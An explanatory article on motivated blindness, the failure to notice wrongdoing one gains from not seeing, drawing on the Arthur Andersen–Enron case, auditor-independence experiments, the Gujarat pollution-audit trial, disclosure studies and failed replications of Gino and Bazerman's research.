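# Motivated blindness: failing to see wrongdoing it pays not to see

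## What motivated blindness means, and why Enron's auditor is the standard example

Motivated blindness is the tendency to miss other people's wrongdoing when the observer would lose something by noticing it. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School and Ann Tenbrunsel of the University of Notre Dame, who both study ethics in organisations, brought the idea to a wide readership in 2011 with their book *Blind Spots* and a magazine article drawn from it. In *Ethical Breakdowns*, Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011) wrote that crooked bosses exist but are rare. They thought employees much more often break the rules because the people in charge do not see what is going on, partly because those people would lose something by seeing it.

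Motivated blindness matters most for people whose job is to check others. Such a person has a conflict of interest when she is supposed to judge impartially but gains from a particular answer. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel worry that she will miss a problem and sincerely report that there is none, rather than see it and keep quiet, which is the more familiar worry.

### The argument about auditors

Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein had made the core of this argument fourteen years earlier in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997). An auditor examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether investors and lenders can rely on them. Auditor independence requires that the auditor have no stake in the company and not depend on it. Yet the company's managers hire the auditor, pay the fees and can end the contract.

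The article's main case was Phar-Mor, an American discount drugstore chain that went bankrupt in 1992. Its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had failed to detect manipulations that overstated earnings by $985 million over three years. Investors who sued pointed out that the partner in charge had been denied a share of profits for selling too few of the firm's services, and had then begun selling them to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. Critics of the profession suspected neglect or corruption. Bazerman and his co-authors thought deliberate collusion was very rare and blamed the relationship between auditor and client, which they believed made objectivity "psychologically impossible" even for the most honest auditor.

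The 1997 article argues that bias affects the auditor's judgement itself, through the self-serving bias, the tendency to reach, sincerely, the conclusion that suits oneself or one's side. The profession's code told auditors not to "knowingly misrepresent facts", which assumes that they first reach a fair judgement and may then be tempted to misreport it. Auditing is especially open to this bias because accounting standards are often ambiguous. Auditors also know the people an unfavourable opinion would hurt, but not the investors who would be hurt by a false one, and the loss of a client is more immediate than the threat of a lawsuit. If this account is right, appeals to honour and threats of punishment will do little, because the auditor does not believe she is doing anything wrong. The evidence for it came from laboratory disputes over a traffic accident; experiments with professional auditors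 test it more directly.

### Three steps

The claim has three steps, and each can fail without the others. The observer has a stake in what she finds. That stake affects how she reads the evidence, so she accepts what suits her and looks for flaws in what does not. As a result, she does not recognise wrongdoing. An auditor might depend on her client and still judge its books fairly. She might also read the books too favourably but still recognise a plain violation. The third step is the distinctive part of the idea, and evidence that a stake biases judgement does not establish it.

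Bazerman and Tenbrunsel do not always keep to the strict definition. In their example, a manager judging an employee he hired may fail to see an infraction at all, or may "quickly explain away any hint of a problem", which requires noticing it first, if only for a moment.

In their other examples, too, they infer blindness from a stake and a failure to act. The large credit rating agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, gave their top grade to low-quality mortgage securities before the crash of 2008. The companies they rated paid them, bought consulting from them, and could take their business to whichever agency seemed laxest. In baseball, clubs and the players' union profited from home runs and did not fully investigate signs of steroid use. Nobody measured what the rating analysts or the baseball officials had noticed, so these cases illustrate the idea but don't test it.

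### Four things that look the same from outside

An overseer who raises no alarm may be wilfully ignorant, meaning that she suspects wrongdoing and deliberately avoids finding it. This may be true of the baseball officials who did not investigate. She may instead be knowingly complicit, meaning that she sees the wrongdoing and goes along with it. Or she may see it and disapprove, but say nothing because she would lose her job if she spoke up.

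Ethical fading, which Tenbrunsel described with the psychologist David Messick, happens when a person stops seeing her own choice as a moral one. The standard case is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture in rear-end collisions. Ford's engineers found the danger in crash tests before the launch. The company weighed the cost of a redesign against the cost of lawsuits and lost lives, and went ahead. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel suspect that few if any of the executives thought they were making an unethical choice, because they treated it purely as a business decision.

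The same case shows how easily the categories can be confused. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel also use the Pinto as an example of motivated blindness, because senior executives failed to recognise their subordinates' misconduct. But they quote a Ford official who was asked whether anyone had told Lee Iacocca, the executive closely involved in the launch, about the tank. The official said nobody had, because "that person would have been fired." Employees who kept quiet out of fear would have left Iacocca uninformed whatever his own motives were.

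The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Penalties can deter an accomplice, and legal protection can help a frightened subordinate speak up. Neither helps much when someone sincerely doesn't see the wrongdoing, which is why Bazerman and Tenbrunsel recommend removing the conflict of interest altogether.

It is not always clear whether someone failed to notice wrongdoing or noticed and did not act, and Bazerman has used himself as an example. In *Seeing what leaders miss*, a Harvard Gazette interview about his 2014 book *The Power of Noticing*, he recalled working as an expert witness for the US government against the tobacco industry. Shortly before he was to testify, he felt pressure from the government's side to weaken his written testimony. The request unsettled him, but he was busy and did nothing. Six weeks later he read that another expert had reported similar pressure, and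 only then did he see how serious the matter might be. Asked, in effect, whether he had not noticed or had noticed and not acted, he answered that the truth is often "somewhere in the middle".

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, has become the usual example of motivated blindness, although *Ethical Breakdowns* does not mention Enron. *Motivated Blindness*, a teaching page from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, credits Tenbrunsel and Bazerman with observing that the accounting firm had strong reasons to ignore what its most profitable client was doing.

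Enron, an energy company, was the seventh-largest listed corporation in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. It had used special-purpose entities, separate companies it created for particular deals, to keep debts and losses out of its published accounts. Andersen audited those accounts and also sold Enron consulting and internal auditing. In 2000 Andersen earned about $52 million from this work, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in the later criminal case, puts the year's total at about $58 million. Some of the money was for advice on the same structures that Andersen's auditors then had to judge.

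Andersen knew the client was risky. In February 1999 David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron team, briefed the audit committee of Enron's board. He wrote on his copy of the talking points that Andersen was "on board" with Enron's practices but that many of them "push limits". In its internal reviews for 1999 and 2000, the firm put Enron in the "Maximum" risk category.

On 5 February 2001 fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email written the next day and recounted by the Senate subcommittee, they discussed the conflict of interest of Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, who also ran and profited from partnerships that did business with Enron. They also discussed earnings that depended on what the email called "intelligent gambling". They kept the client because they judged that Andersen had suitable people and processes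 to manage the risk. Fox News reported in January 2002, when Enron dismissed the firm, that the partners had also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. A memo to Duncan recommended finding out whether the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would accept the partnership arrangement, but Duncan told congressional investigators that nobody had done so.

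Carl Bass, an Andersen partner, had been objecting to Enron's accounting since 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. He belonged to the Professional Standards Group, an internal unit that advised Andersen's auditors on accounting questions. He questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to show on a deal with the video chain Blockbuster. He also objected to the Raptors, four special-purpose entities that shielded Enron's accounts from investment losses and depended on Enron's own shares. Enron's executives complained about him to Duncan. A handwritten note by an Andersen executive, quoted in Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*, reads "Client sees need to replace Carl". In March 2001 Andersen took Bass off his Enron role at Enron's request. Some of the Houston team's memos wrongly recorded him as supporting some aspects of the Raptors,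 and the team didn't correct them until that autumn.

In September 2001 senior Andersen staff discovered that the Enron team had let the company combine the four Raptors in its accounts, which concealed sharp losses in some of them. Andersen's own experts called this a "black and white" violation of accounting rules. On 10 October Michael Odom, a partner who supervised Duncan, urged staff to follow the firm's policy on discarding documents. If they destroyed a file in the normal course and a lawsuit was filed the next day, he said, "that's great". The policy forbade destroying anything related to threatened litigation. Duncan told the whole Enron team to comply with the policy on 23 October, after the SEC had asked Enron for documents. Staff shredded paper and deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files until 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

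A jury convicted Arthur Andersen in 2002 of corruptly persuading its employees to destroy documents. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction on 31 May 2005 in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed" its conduct was lawful, but the Court read the statute as covering only people conscious of wrongdoing. Legal experts told the New York Times that the ruling did not settle whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent. The verdict and the reversal both concerned the shredding, and neither decided what the auditors had believed about Enron's accounts in the years before.

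### How much of the case blindness explains

Andersen's auditors clearly had a stake in keeping Enron as a client. The firm was very large and could have survived losing one client, but *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock, Bazerman and colleagues, 2006) points out that a partner's career can depend on a single account even when the firm's survival does not.

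The best evidence in the case for the second step is the contrast between Bass and the team in Houston, who worked for the same firm and considered some of the same transactions. Bass, whose job was to advise on standards, thought that Andersen could not support some of them, but the team, which dealt with Enron every day, approved them. One would expect this difference if closeness to a client biases judgement, but also if Bass knew the rules better, or if the Houston team privately agreed with him and gave the client what it wanted.

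Duncan's 1999 note could reflect a sincere misjudgement. An auditor can honestly believe that a practice is close to the limit but within it, and a large fee may make that easier to believe. The partners' meeting of February 2001 is harder to call blindness, because those present named Fastow's conflict of interest and discussed it at length. If their interests misled them, it was about how much the problem mattered and whether they could manage it. The failure to follow up the question about the SEC looks more like wilful ignorance, though ordinary neglect could also explain it.

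Knowing compliance explains what happened to Bass better than motivated blindness does. Enron's executives wanted him gone because he objected, and Andersen removed him. The Department of Justice's brief, which does not name the accountant, gives the firm's explanation that he was "not sufficiently on board with Enron's accounting attitude." That complaint shows that the firm had heard his objections. Removing him may still have produced a kind of blindness in the firm, since it left the account to people less inclined to object. But that blindness would have resulted from a staffing decision made by someone who knew about the objections.

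Motivated blindness explains Andersen's conduct least well in the autumn of 2001. On 15 October Duncan warned Enron that wording in its forthcoming press release "could be misconstrued or misunderstood by investors", according to a memo described in the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Memo Cites Objections*. Nancy Temple, a lawyer at the firm, then suggested deleting language that might imply Andersen had found the release misleading. Two weeks later, according to the Supreme Court's opinion, Duncan began to destroy a document with the words "smoking gun" written on it, in front of a colleague who cautioned him to keep such papers. Whatever his intent in the legal sense, he had noticed that the document was dangerous.

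The bankruptcy court's examiner concluded in *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (Batson, 2003) that the evidence would allow a court to find that Andersen had been professionally negligent, and also that it had knowingly aided and abetted Enron officers in breaching their duties. An Andersen spokesman called the allegations "categorically untrue", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Examiner Says Lay Is Liable*.

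Moore and colleagues suggest how an auditor's early blindness could turn into complicity. In their account, the auditor first lets a borderline practice pass, then excuses something slightly worse to justify the earlier decision, then endorses a clear violation, and by the fourth year is helping the client hide it. Whether people accept wrongdoing more readily when it grows by small steps is a separate experimental question. At Andersen, though, Duncan was writing about pushed limits in February 1999 and Bass was objecting before that year ended, so any innocent stage either came before these documents or was already mixed with awareness.

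Moore and colleagues also warn against searching for a memo that proves corrupt intent, because an auditor with an unconscious bias would never write one. That is fair, but the absence of a memo isn't evidence of blindness either, since a careful accomplice wouldn't leave one. To tell the two apart, a study has to give auditors the same books but different stakes, and then ask them in private what they think the books show.

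## How working for one side changes an overseer's judgement

Three experiments come close to this design. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports the first, a test of 139 professional auditors whom one of the Big Four accounting firms had recently hired from the collapsed Arthur Andersen. Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a media company pays $200 million for a money-losing football team whose liabilities exceed its assets by $12 million. The company records the whole $212 million difference between the price and the team's net assets as goodwill, an asset representing what a business is worth beyond its separate parts.

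Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The other half read that they were working for an outsider who was thinking of investing in the company. Everyone then said whether they would accept the company's accounts and what they thought the right figures were.

Auditors working for the company accepted its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for auditors working for the investor. If the client made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a hundred (p = .037). The auditors' own figures differed in the same direction, but Moore and colleagues report that this difference was not significant (p = .081). The test statistic printed beside that p-value would give about .046, so one of the two must be wrong.

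An eight-point gap is small, but the experiment gave the auditors little reason to be biased. The client was imaginary, nobody paid them a fee, and they did not have to defend their answers. They had also signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", and several worried that Andersen's fate would reflect badly on them. But every auditor had a client of some kind, so the gap may come as much from strictness on the investor's behalf as from leniency towards the company. The investor's auditors also had to say whether the company was a good investment, which could have made them more cautious.

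The result reached the public well before the full paper did. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore used it in a 2002 Harvard Business Review article, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*. According to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*, they wrote that auditors hired by the client were 30 percent more likely to approve the accounts. That is a relative figure, and it sounds larger than eight points. The article claimed that money biases honest auditors without their knowing it. The trade paper's columnist doubted that accountants needed a Harvard professor to tell them that money biases audits, but that is a broader claim. The first experiment can't test whether auditors are unaware of the bias, because it did not separate what they believed from what they were willing to approve.

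### What the agents believed in private

The second experiment did separate them. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, most of them in their twenties, and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same packet about a company called E-Settle. The buyer and the seller each announced what they thought the company was worth, and their agents endorsed the figure or suggested changes. The buyer and seller then bargained over the price.

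Each agent also wrote a private estimate that only the experimenter would see, and was asked to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued E-Settle at $14 million, and an agent whose private estimate came within $3 million of theirs earned an extra $3. An agent who had only been pretending for her client's sake therefore had a reason to stop. The table gives the average results in millions of dollars, along with those of the third experiment, which used the same company and much the same procedure.

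| Agents | Private estimate | Distance from the experts' 14 | How far they thought their role had moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, buyers' agents | 9.8 | 4.2 below | 0.13 down |
| Second experiment, sellers' agents | 17.6 | 3.6 above | 0.89 up |
| Third experiment, buyers' agents | 11.3 | 2.7 below | 0.61 down |
| Third experiment, sellers' agents | 16.5 | 2.5 above | 1.14 up |

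In the second experiment, people who had read the same packet ended up $7.8 million apart. This gap is a better measure of the bias than the distance from $14 million, because it doesn't depend on the professors being right. The agents thought their roles had moved them by about $1 million in total, roughly an eighth of the gap. (The paper's text puts the sellers' agents $2.9 million above the experts, which does not match its own mean of $17.6 million. The agents underestimated their bias on either figure.)

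The agents were also poor judges of their own accuracy. They could double the $3 reward by betting that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts', but those with closer estimates were no more likely to bet. In the third experiment, 57% took the bet, although only 25% of the estimates were close enough to win.

This is good evidence that working for one side changes what people believe as well as what they say. Moore and colleagues discuss another possible explanation, that the agents may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just said in public. They reply that people often bring their beliefs into line with their public statements, so the wish for consistency may produce a sincere bias. That is plausible, but $3 is little reason to contradict oneself, and some agents may have repeated a figure they did not believe.

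### Affiliation mattered more than money

The second experiment also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus a share that grew as the price moved in their client's favour. A third group received $3 plus up to $10 that the client could choose to give them afterwards, an arrangement meant to imitate an auditor who hopes for more business. Moore and colleagues expected a larger financial interest to produce a larger bias, but the form of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. With only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

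Pay did affect what the agents said in public. Agents who hoped for future business endorsed their client's figure without changes only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time in the other two groups. The changes they suggested usually moved the figure further in the client's favour.

In the third experiment every agent received a flat $9, but their closeness to their clients varied. Some never met the client, some sat beside the client and exchanged only paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes talking about their home towns and hobbies. Closeness made no significant difference either. Agents who never met their clients were biased in the client's favour by an average of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but chance could explain that difference (p = .11).

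So being on one side was enough to produce a bias in both experiments, and neither money nor acquaintance clearly changed its size. This fits poorly with the theory that people fail to see wrongdoing when it pays not to see it. An agent on a flat fee lost nothing by being impartial in private and could earn $3 for it, and Moore and colleagues concede that it is hard to call such an agent self-serving.

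They offer two explanations. One is that a person who has argued for a high price still has those arguments in mind when she later tries to be fair, so the bias comes from having argued a side and needs no motive. The other is that money gives people an obvious excuse for taking a side, so they don't have to persuade themselves that the side was right. Without that excuse, they change their belief to fit what they have done. If either explanation is right, removing an overseer's financial stake, for instance by paying an AI company's model testers in cash instead of shares, would not remove the bias that comes from belonging to one side.

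The agents were partly aware of their bias but badly underestimated it. In the second experiment, agents asked to rate how far their role had biased their private estimate, on a scale from 0 to 10, gave an average of 4.6. A warning about bias would therefore tell such people something they already partly know, and they would probably still correct for it too little. However, the agents were valuing a company, which is a different task from looking for wrongdoing.

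### A competing loyalty

If taking a client's side biases an overseer, loyalty to another group might reduce that bias. King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, tested this in reply to the 1997 claim that objectivity is psychologically impossible for auditors. Students played a game in pairs, one as a manager and one as an auditor, although the instructions used neither word. In each round the manager took about 48, 70 or 88 percent of an investor's money. The auditor guessed which, and the guess determined how thorough and expensive the audit would be. An auditor who trusted the manager to take the smallest share caught him 29% of the time, while one who expected him to take the largest caught him 53% of the time. The auditor earned most by trusting a manager who took the smallest share, but a manager facing a trusting auditor earned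 most by taking the largest. The auditors learned how much the managers had taken only after the main part of the game.

At baseline, the auditors trusted the manager in 42% of rounds. In another version, the pairs first played five "Get Acquainted" rounds in which nobody's choice affected the pay, and the manager could then send a message promising to take the smallest share. The auditors now trusted the manager in 68% of rounds. The managers exploited this trust, taking the largest share in 62% of rounds, compared with 46% at baseline.

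King then kept the friendly contact but made the auditors into a team. They wore name tags, chose a team name and worked through a quiz together. They also knew that whoever incurred the most damages for undetected fraud would have their name posted on the board. Trust fell to 48%, not significantly different from the baseline. King concluded that the bias is real but that group ties can neutralise it, and recommended that accounting firms build cohesive audit teams.

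The study was small, with eleven pairs in each version. Its main tests treat about 200 choices per version as separate observations, although the same few people made them. Counting each player once gives the same pattern but weaker statistical significance. The team treatment also combined belonging to a group with the threat of public embarrassment, so the experiment cannot show which one had the effect.

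King's result has a deeper problem as a reply to Bazerman. An auditor who trusted a cheating manager lost money by it, so she was gullible rather than self-serving, and she had no ambiguous accounts to interpret. Still, the result counts against the word "impossible", and it is consistent with the E-Settle finding that affiliation matters. It also suggests that the effect of affiliation may depend on the group's shared aim. King's teams had a shared reason to avoid damages, whereas a close-knit team that wanted to keep the client happy would presumably push its members towards favouring the client.

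### Changing who pays the auditor

The stakes in these laboratory games were a few dollars. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the incentives of working auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licences for filing false reports, but almost nobody checked the reports.

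The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900), when plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
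- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they paid auditors more if their readings had been close to the engineers'.

To see how honest the old system was, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the plants that had kept it. The auditors reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, while the engineers found 59% over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

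The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the change can't be explained by better auditors joining the scheme. The plants then polluted less, and nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, which faced the heaviest penalties. The regulator adopted random assignment for its audit system in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

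This evidence that an auditor's terms of employment affect her reports is much stronger than the evidence from the laboratory. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, but they have some evidence about the bonus. Pollution readings in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonus for accuracy began. They also cite similar evidence from credit rating agencies. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies, where one agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

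Much of the Gujarat trial suggests that the auditors were lying rather than blind. Under the old system an audit often cost less than taking the readings would have, so some auditors probably never took them, and making up a reading is not a sincere misreading of the evidence. The auditors also became far more accurate once someone checked their work and rewarded accuracy, as one would expect of people who could have told the truth all along. A reward for accuracy did not rid the E-Settle agents of their bias, though the comparison is imperfect because a second team can repeat a pollution reading, whereas nobody can measure what a company is really worth. The trial measured what auditors reported, not what they believed, so it supports Bazerman's remedy of making the auditor independent of the client but not his diagnosis.

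### Disclosing the conflict

Reforms like Gujarat's are rare. More often, the overseer keeps her stake but must disclose it. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes such disclosure.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. In their experiment, which involved 146 students according to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, some students estimated the value of jars of coins with the help of an adviser. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this, their advice became more biased, and the people they advised did not discount it enough to compensate.

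Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers feel that having given fair warning makes exaggeration more acceptable, and they expect the listener to discount their advice, so they exaggerate more to compensate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later studied both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Neither requires the adviser to believe her own advice, so this research is about whether disclosure works and provides little evidence on whether conflicted people are blind. The E-Settle results help explain why listeners struggle to correct for an adviser's bias. They would need to know its size, and even the agents who had the bias guessed only about an eighth of it.

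In a later experiment described by Carnegie Mellon University, 97 pairs played an online game in which an adviser helped someone estimate the number of filled dots on a grid. Disclosing the adviser's conflict of interest again made the advice worse. But the same researchers found that when advisers could refuse the conflict, more of them did so if they would have to disclose it. Requiring disclosure may therefore help by discouraging advisers from accepting a stake.

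The effect of disclosure on listeners also varies. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, six experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people can trust advice less after an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they know what the adviser stands to gain and feel obliged to help. *The paradox of disclosure*, a review by Sah (2023), reports that others take the disclosure as a sign of expertise.

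Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers have to compete for clients. This is not very reassuring for auditing, because the client is the company being audited. The Gujarat auditors also competed for business, and a reputation for leniency helped them get it.

Some experiments have found that disclosure improves advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that such experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the objection matters for auditors. An auditor who knows she is distorting the truth may stop when she has to declare her interest, but one who sincerely believes her opinion can declare the same interest and see nothing to correct.

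## Do people fail to notice the wrongdoing itself?

The E-Settle agents misjudged a company's value, which honest people can disagree about. It takes separate evidence to show whether a stake can also keep people from noticing plain misconduct.

For years the best-known evidence came from Bazerman and the behavioural scientist Francesca Gino. Their paper *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported a slippery-slope effect, in which people accepted wrongdoing that grew in small steps more readily than the same wrongdoing done all at once. *Ethical Breakdowns* then presented the result to managers.

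### The jars of pennies

In the first of their four studies, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies on a computer screen. They first guessed the contents themselves, then became approvers, who saw a photograph with someone else's estimate below it and accepted or rejected the estimate. To accept, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10% of the true amount. They earned 4% of every estimate they accepted and nothing for those they rejected. The computer checked one time in ten and fined them $5 if they had accepted an estimate that was off by more than 10%.

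The jars always held about $10. For half the approvers, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they climbed by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates. Approvers who had seen the estimates climb gradually accepted 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump.

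The other three studies used the same jars and changed the approvers' task or pay.

| Study | People | How approvers earned money | Accepted after a gradual rise | Accepted after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76 | 4% of accepted estimates, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| Second (two inflated rounds only) | 74 | Same as the first | 43% | 12% |
| Third, with a stake | 73 | Same as the first | 56% | 32% |
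| Third, without a stake | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| Fourth | 65 | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

Both groups in the first study had the same stake, so the difference between them could show an effect of gradualness but not that self-interest blinds anyone. Approvers also stood to gain almost nothing by knowingly accepting a false estimate of $14, which earned them 56 cents but carried a one-in-ten chance of a $5 fine, an average loss of 50 cents.

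The two groups also had different information. Approvers in the jump group had seen ten accurate estimates of very similar jars, so they knew roughly how much such a jar held. Approvers in the gradual group had seen increasingly wrong estimates. They may have accepted $14 because they had learned less about how much the jars held, without any lapse in moral attention.

Gino and Bazerman acknowledged that the first study could not show whether approvers believed the estimates they signed for. In the second study, after twelve rounds of approving, they asked people to estimate the contents of four more jars themselves and paid them only for estimates within 10% of the true amount. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the jump group's $10.23. The gradual increases had apparently raised people's own estimates, but not close to $14. Many approvers in the gradual group had thus signed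 for a figure well above what they would have guessed.

The third study did vary the stake. Approvers who earned money by accepting estimates accepted an average of 2.67 of the six inflated ones, compared with 1.37 for approvers on a flat fee. Afterward, people completed word fragments that could become either a word about dishonesty, such as "fraud", or a neutral one, such as "fruit". Gino and Bazerman took fewer dishonesty words and faster decisions as signs that people were not consciously weighing the ethics. A gradual rise in the estimates produced both signs. The stake made no significant difference to the words, and approvers with a stake took slightly longer to decide, 6.8 seconds compared with 6.25. On Gino and Bazerman's own reading of these measures, the stake made people more lenient but no less aware of the ethics, which counts against motivated blindness.

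In the fourth study, approvers who earned money for accuracy rejected most of the inflated estimates, even after a gradual rise. They could evidently tell that something was wrong when they were paid to. This result is equally consistent with motivated blindness and with approvers in the earlier studies simply lying. Gino and Bazerman could not distinguish the two explanations because they asked people for their own estimates in the second study and varied the stake in the third, but never did both in the same study.

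### What became of the result

These details matter less now that Bodenschatz and Walkowitz (2024) have tested 681 people, far more than the four original studies combined, and found no general slippery-slope effect.

Bazerman himself then took part in a direct replication, which repeated the study with the same design, and the result did not recur. He reported this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators state where the data in their joint papers came from, and wrote there in February 2025 that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. His statement does not give the number of people tested or the size of the difference found, so it is hard to tell whether the effect is absent or just much smaller than first reported. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, part of a public register of replications, lists one failed replication of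 the 2009 paper and no successful one.

Bazerman also stated that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had not had access to the raw data. He said he does not have the data needed to reproduce the results, so nobody can check them using his files. A failed replication is not evidence of fraud, and the published allegations against Gino concern other papers.

Gradual change may still affect people's own behavior, although the findings conflict. Welsh and colleagues found that people cheated more when the opportunities grew gradually, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. Köbis and colleagues found that people were more likely to bribe when the chance came suddenly, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. Neither result concerns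 an observer judging someone else. Moore and colleagues' account of auditors who slide from a borderline approval into complicity therefore has little experimental support at present, though it might still describe some real auditors.

### Judging conduct by its outcome

In a second paper, written with Lisa Shu in 2010, Gino and Bazerman reported that people judge the same conduct more harshly when it happens to turn out badly, especially if they know who the victim is. This might be another reason observers overlook misconduct, since an overseer who judged this way would tend to excuse a dangerous practice until it hurt somebody.

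Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), including Bazerman, repeated a study from the 2010 paper in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*. Their main analysis, registered in advance, did not confirm the original result. Bazerman disowned the 2010 paper in a second statement on Many Co-Authors, in nearly the same words as his first. In May 2025, after another failed replication, he added a third statement there about a 2011 paper on cheating and "motivated forgetting".

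People do judge decisions by how they turn out. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a classic 1988 experiment with 692 participants and again found that people rated medical decisions more favourably when the outcome was good. But participants were rating the quality of a decision, not whether someone had behaved unethically. A tendency to judge by outcomes would also affect observers with no stake, so even a successful replication of the 2010 study would have provided little evidence about motivated blindness.

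These failures remove much of the evidence that people overlook other people's misconduct, as opposed to misjudging an ambiguous question in their own side's favour. They do not affect the auditor and E-Settle experiments, which did not involve Gino.

### Does a stake change what people see?

*Justifications Shape Ethical Blind Spots* (Pittarello and colleagues, 2015) reports a better test of perception. People saw several dice on a screen and were asked to report the number on the die nearest to where a cross had just appeared. Their pay depended on the number they reported. When it was hard to tell which die was nearest, they tended to make mistakes that raised their pay, reporting the second-nearest die more often when it showed a higher number. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also shifted towards the more profitable die.

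This experiment comes closer to showing blindness than any of the jar studies, because it measured where people looked as well as what they reported. It supports the idea that a stake in the outcome can steer attention. But the participants were watching dice, and the only possible wrongdoing was their own false report, whereas an overseer has to notice what somebody else has done. Where a person looks also doesn't show whether she made an honest mistake, because someone looking for an excuse to report a six would also look at the six.

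Research on group loyalty is closer to the overseer's position. Valdesolo and DeSteno reported in 2007 that people judged an unfair act less harshly when they or a member of their own group had committed it. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy* records that a preregistered replication by Robertson and colleagues (2024) failed to reproduce the original findings, though it did find some favouritism towards people's own groups. Even the original result concerned how harshly people judged an act they had all noticed, because the experimenters had put it in front of them.

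The third step of the claim, that someone with a stake fails to recognise another person's wrongdoing, has very little direct support. It could still be true, since working for one side changes what people privately believe and money can affect where they look. But both effects appeared where the right answer was unclear, so they give much more reason to expect blindness to borderline misconduct, such as an aggressive reading of an accounting rule, than to plain violations.

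### Bazerman's own case

Bazerman has since had to ask the same question about himself. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports* that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of at the end. Bazerman was one of the five authors, along with Gino and Dan Ariely of Duke University. According to Byrne's (2026) review of *Inside An Academic Scandal*, several journals had rejected an earlier version. Gino then invited Ariely to add data from an insurance company, and a leading journal accepted the paper.

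According to Byrne, its success brought Bazerman and other co-authors consulting work and new research opportunities. When Ethical Systems asked Bazerman, for its *Featured Expert of the Month*, which finding he would most like to highlight, he chose this one. The idea also reached governments. BuzzFeed News reported that the US tax authority credited it with bringing in an extra $1.6 million from government vendors in a single quarter.

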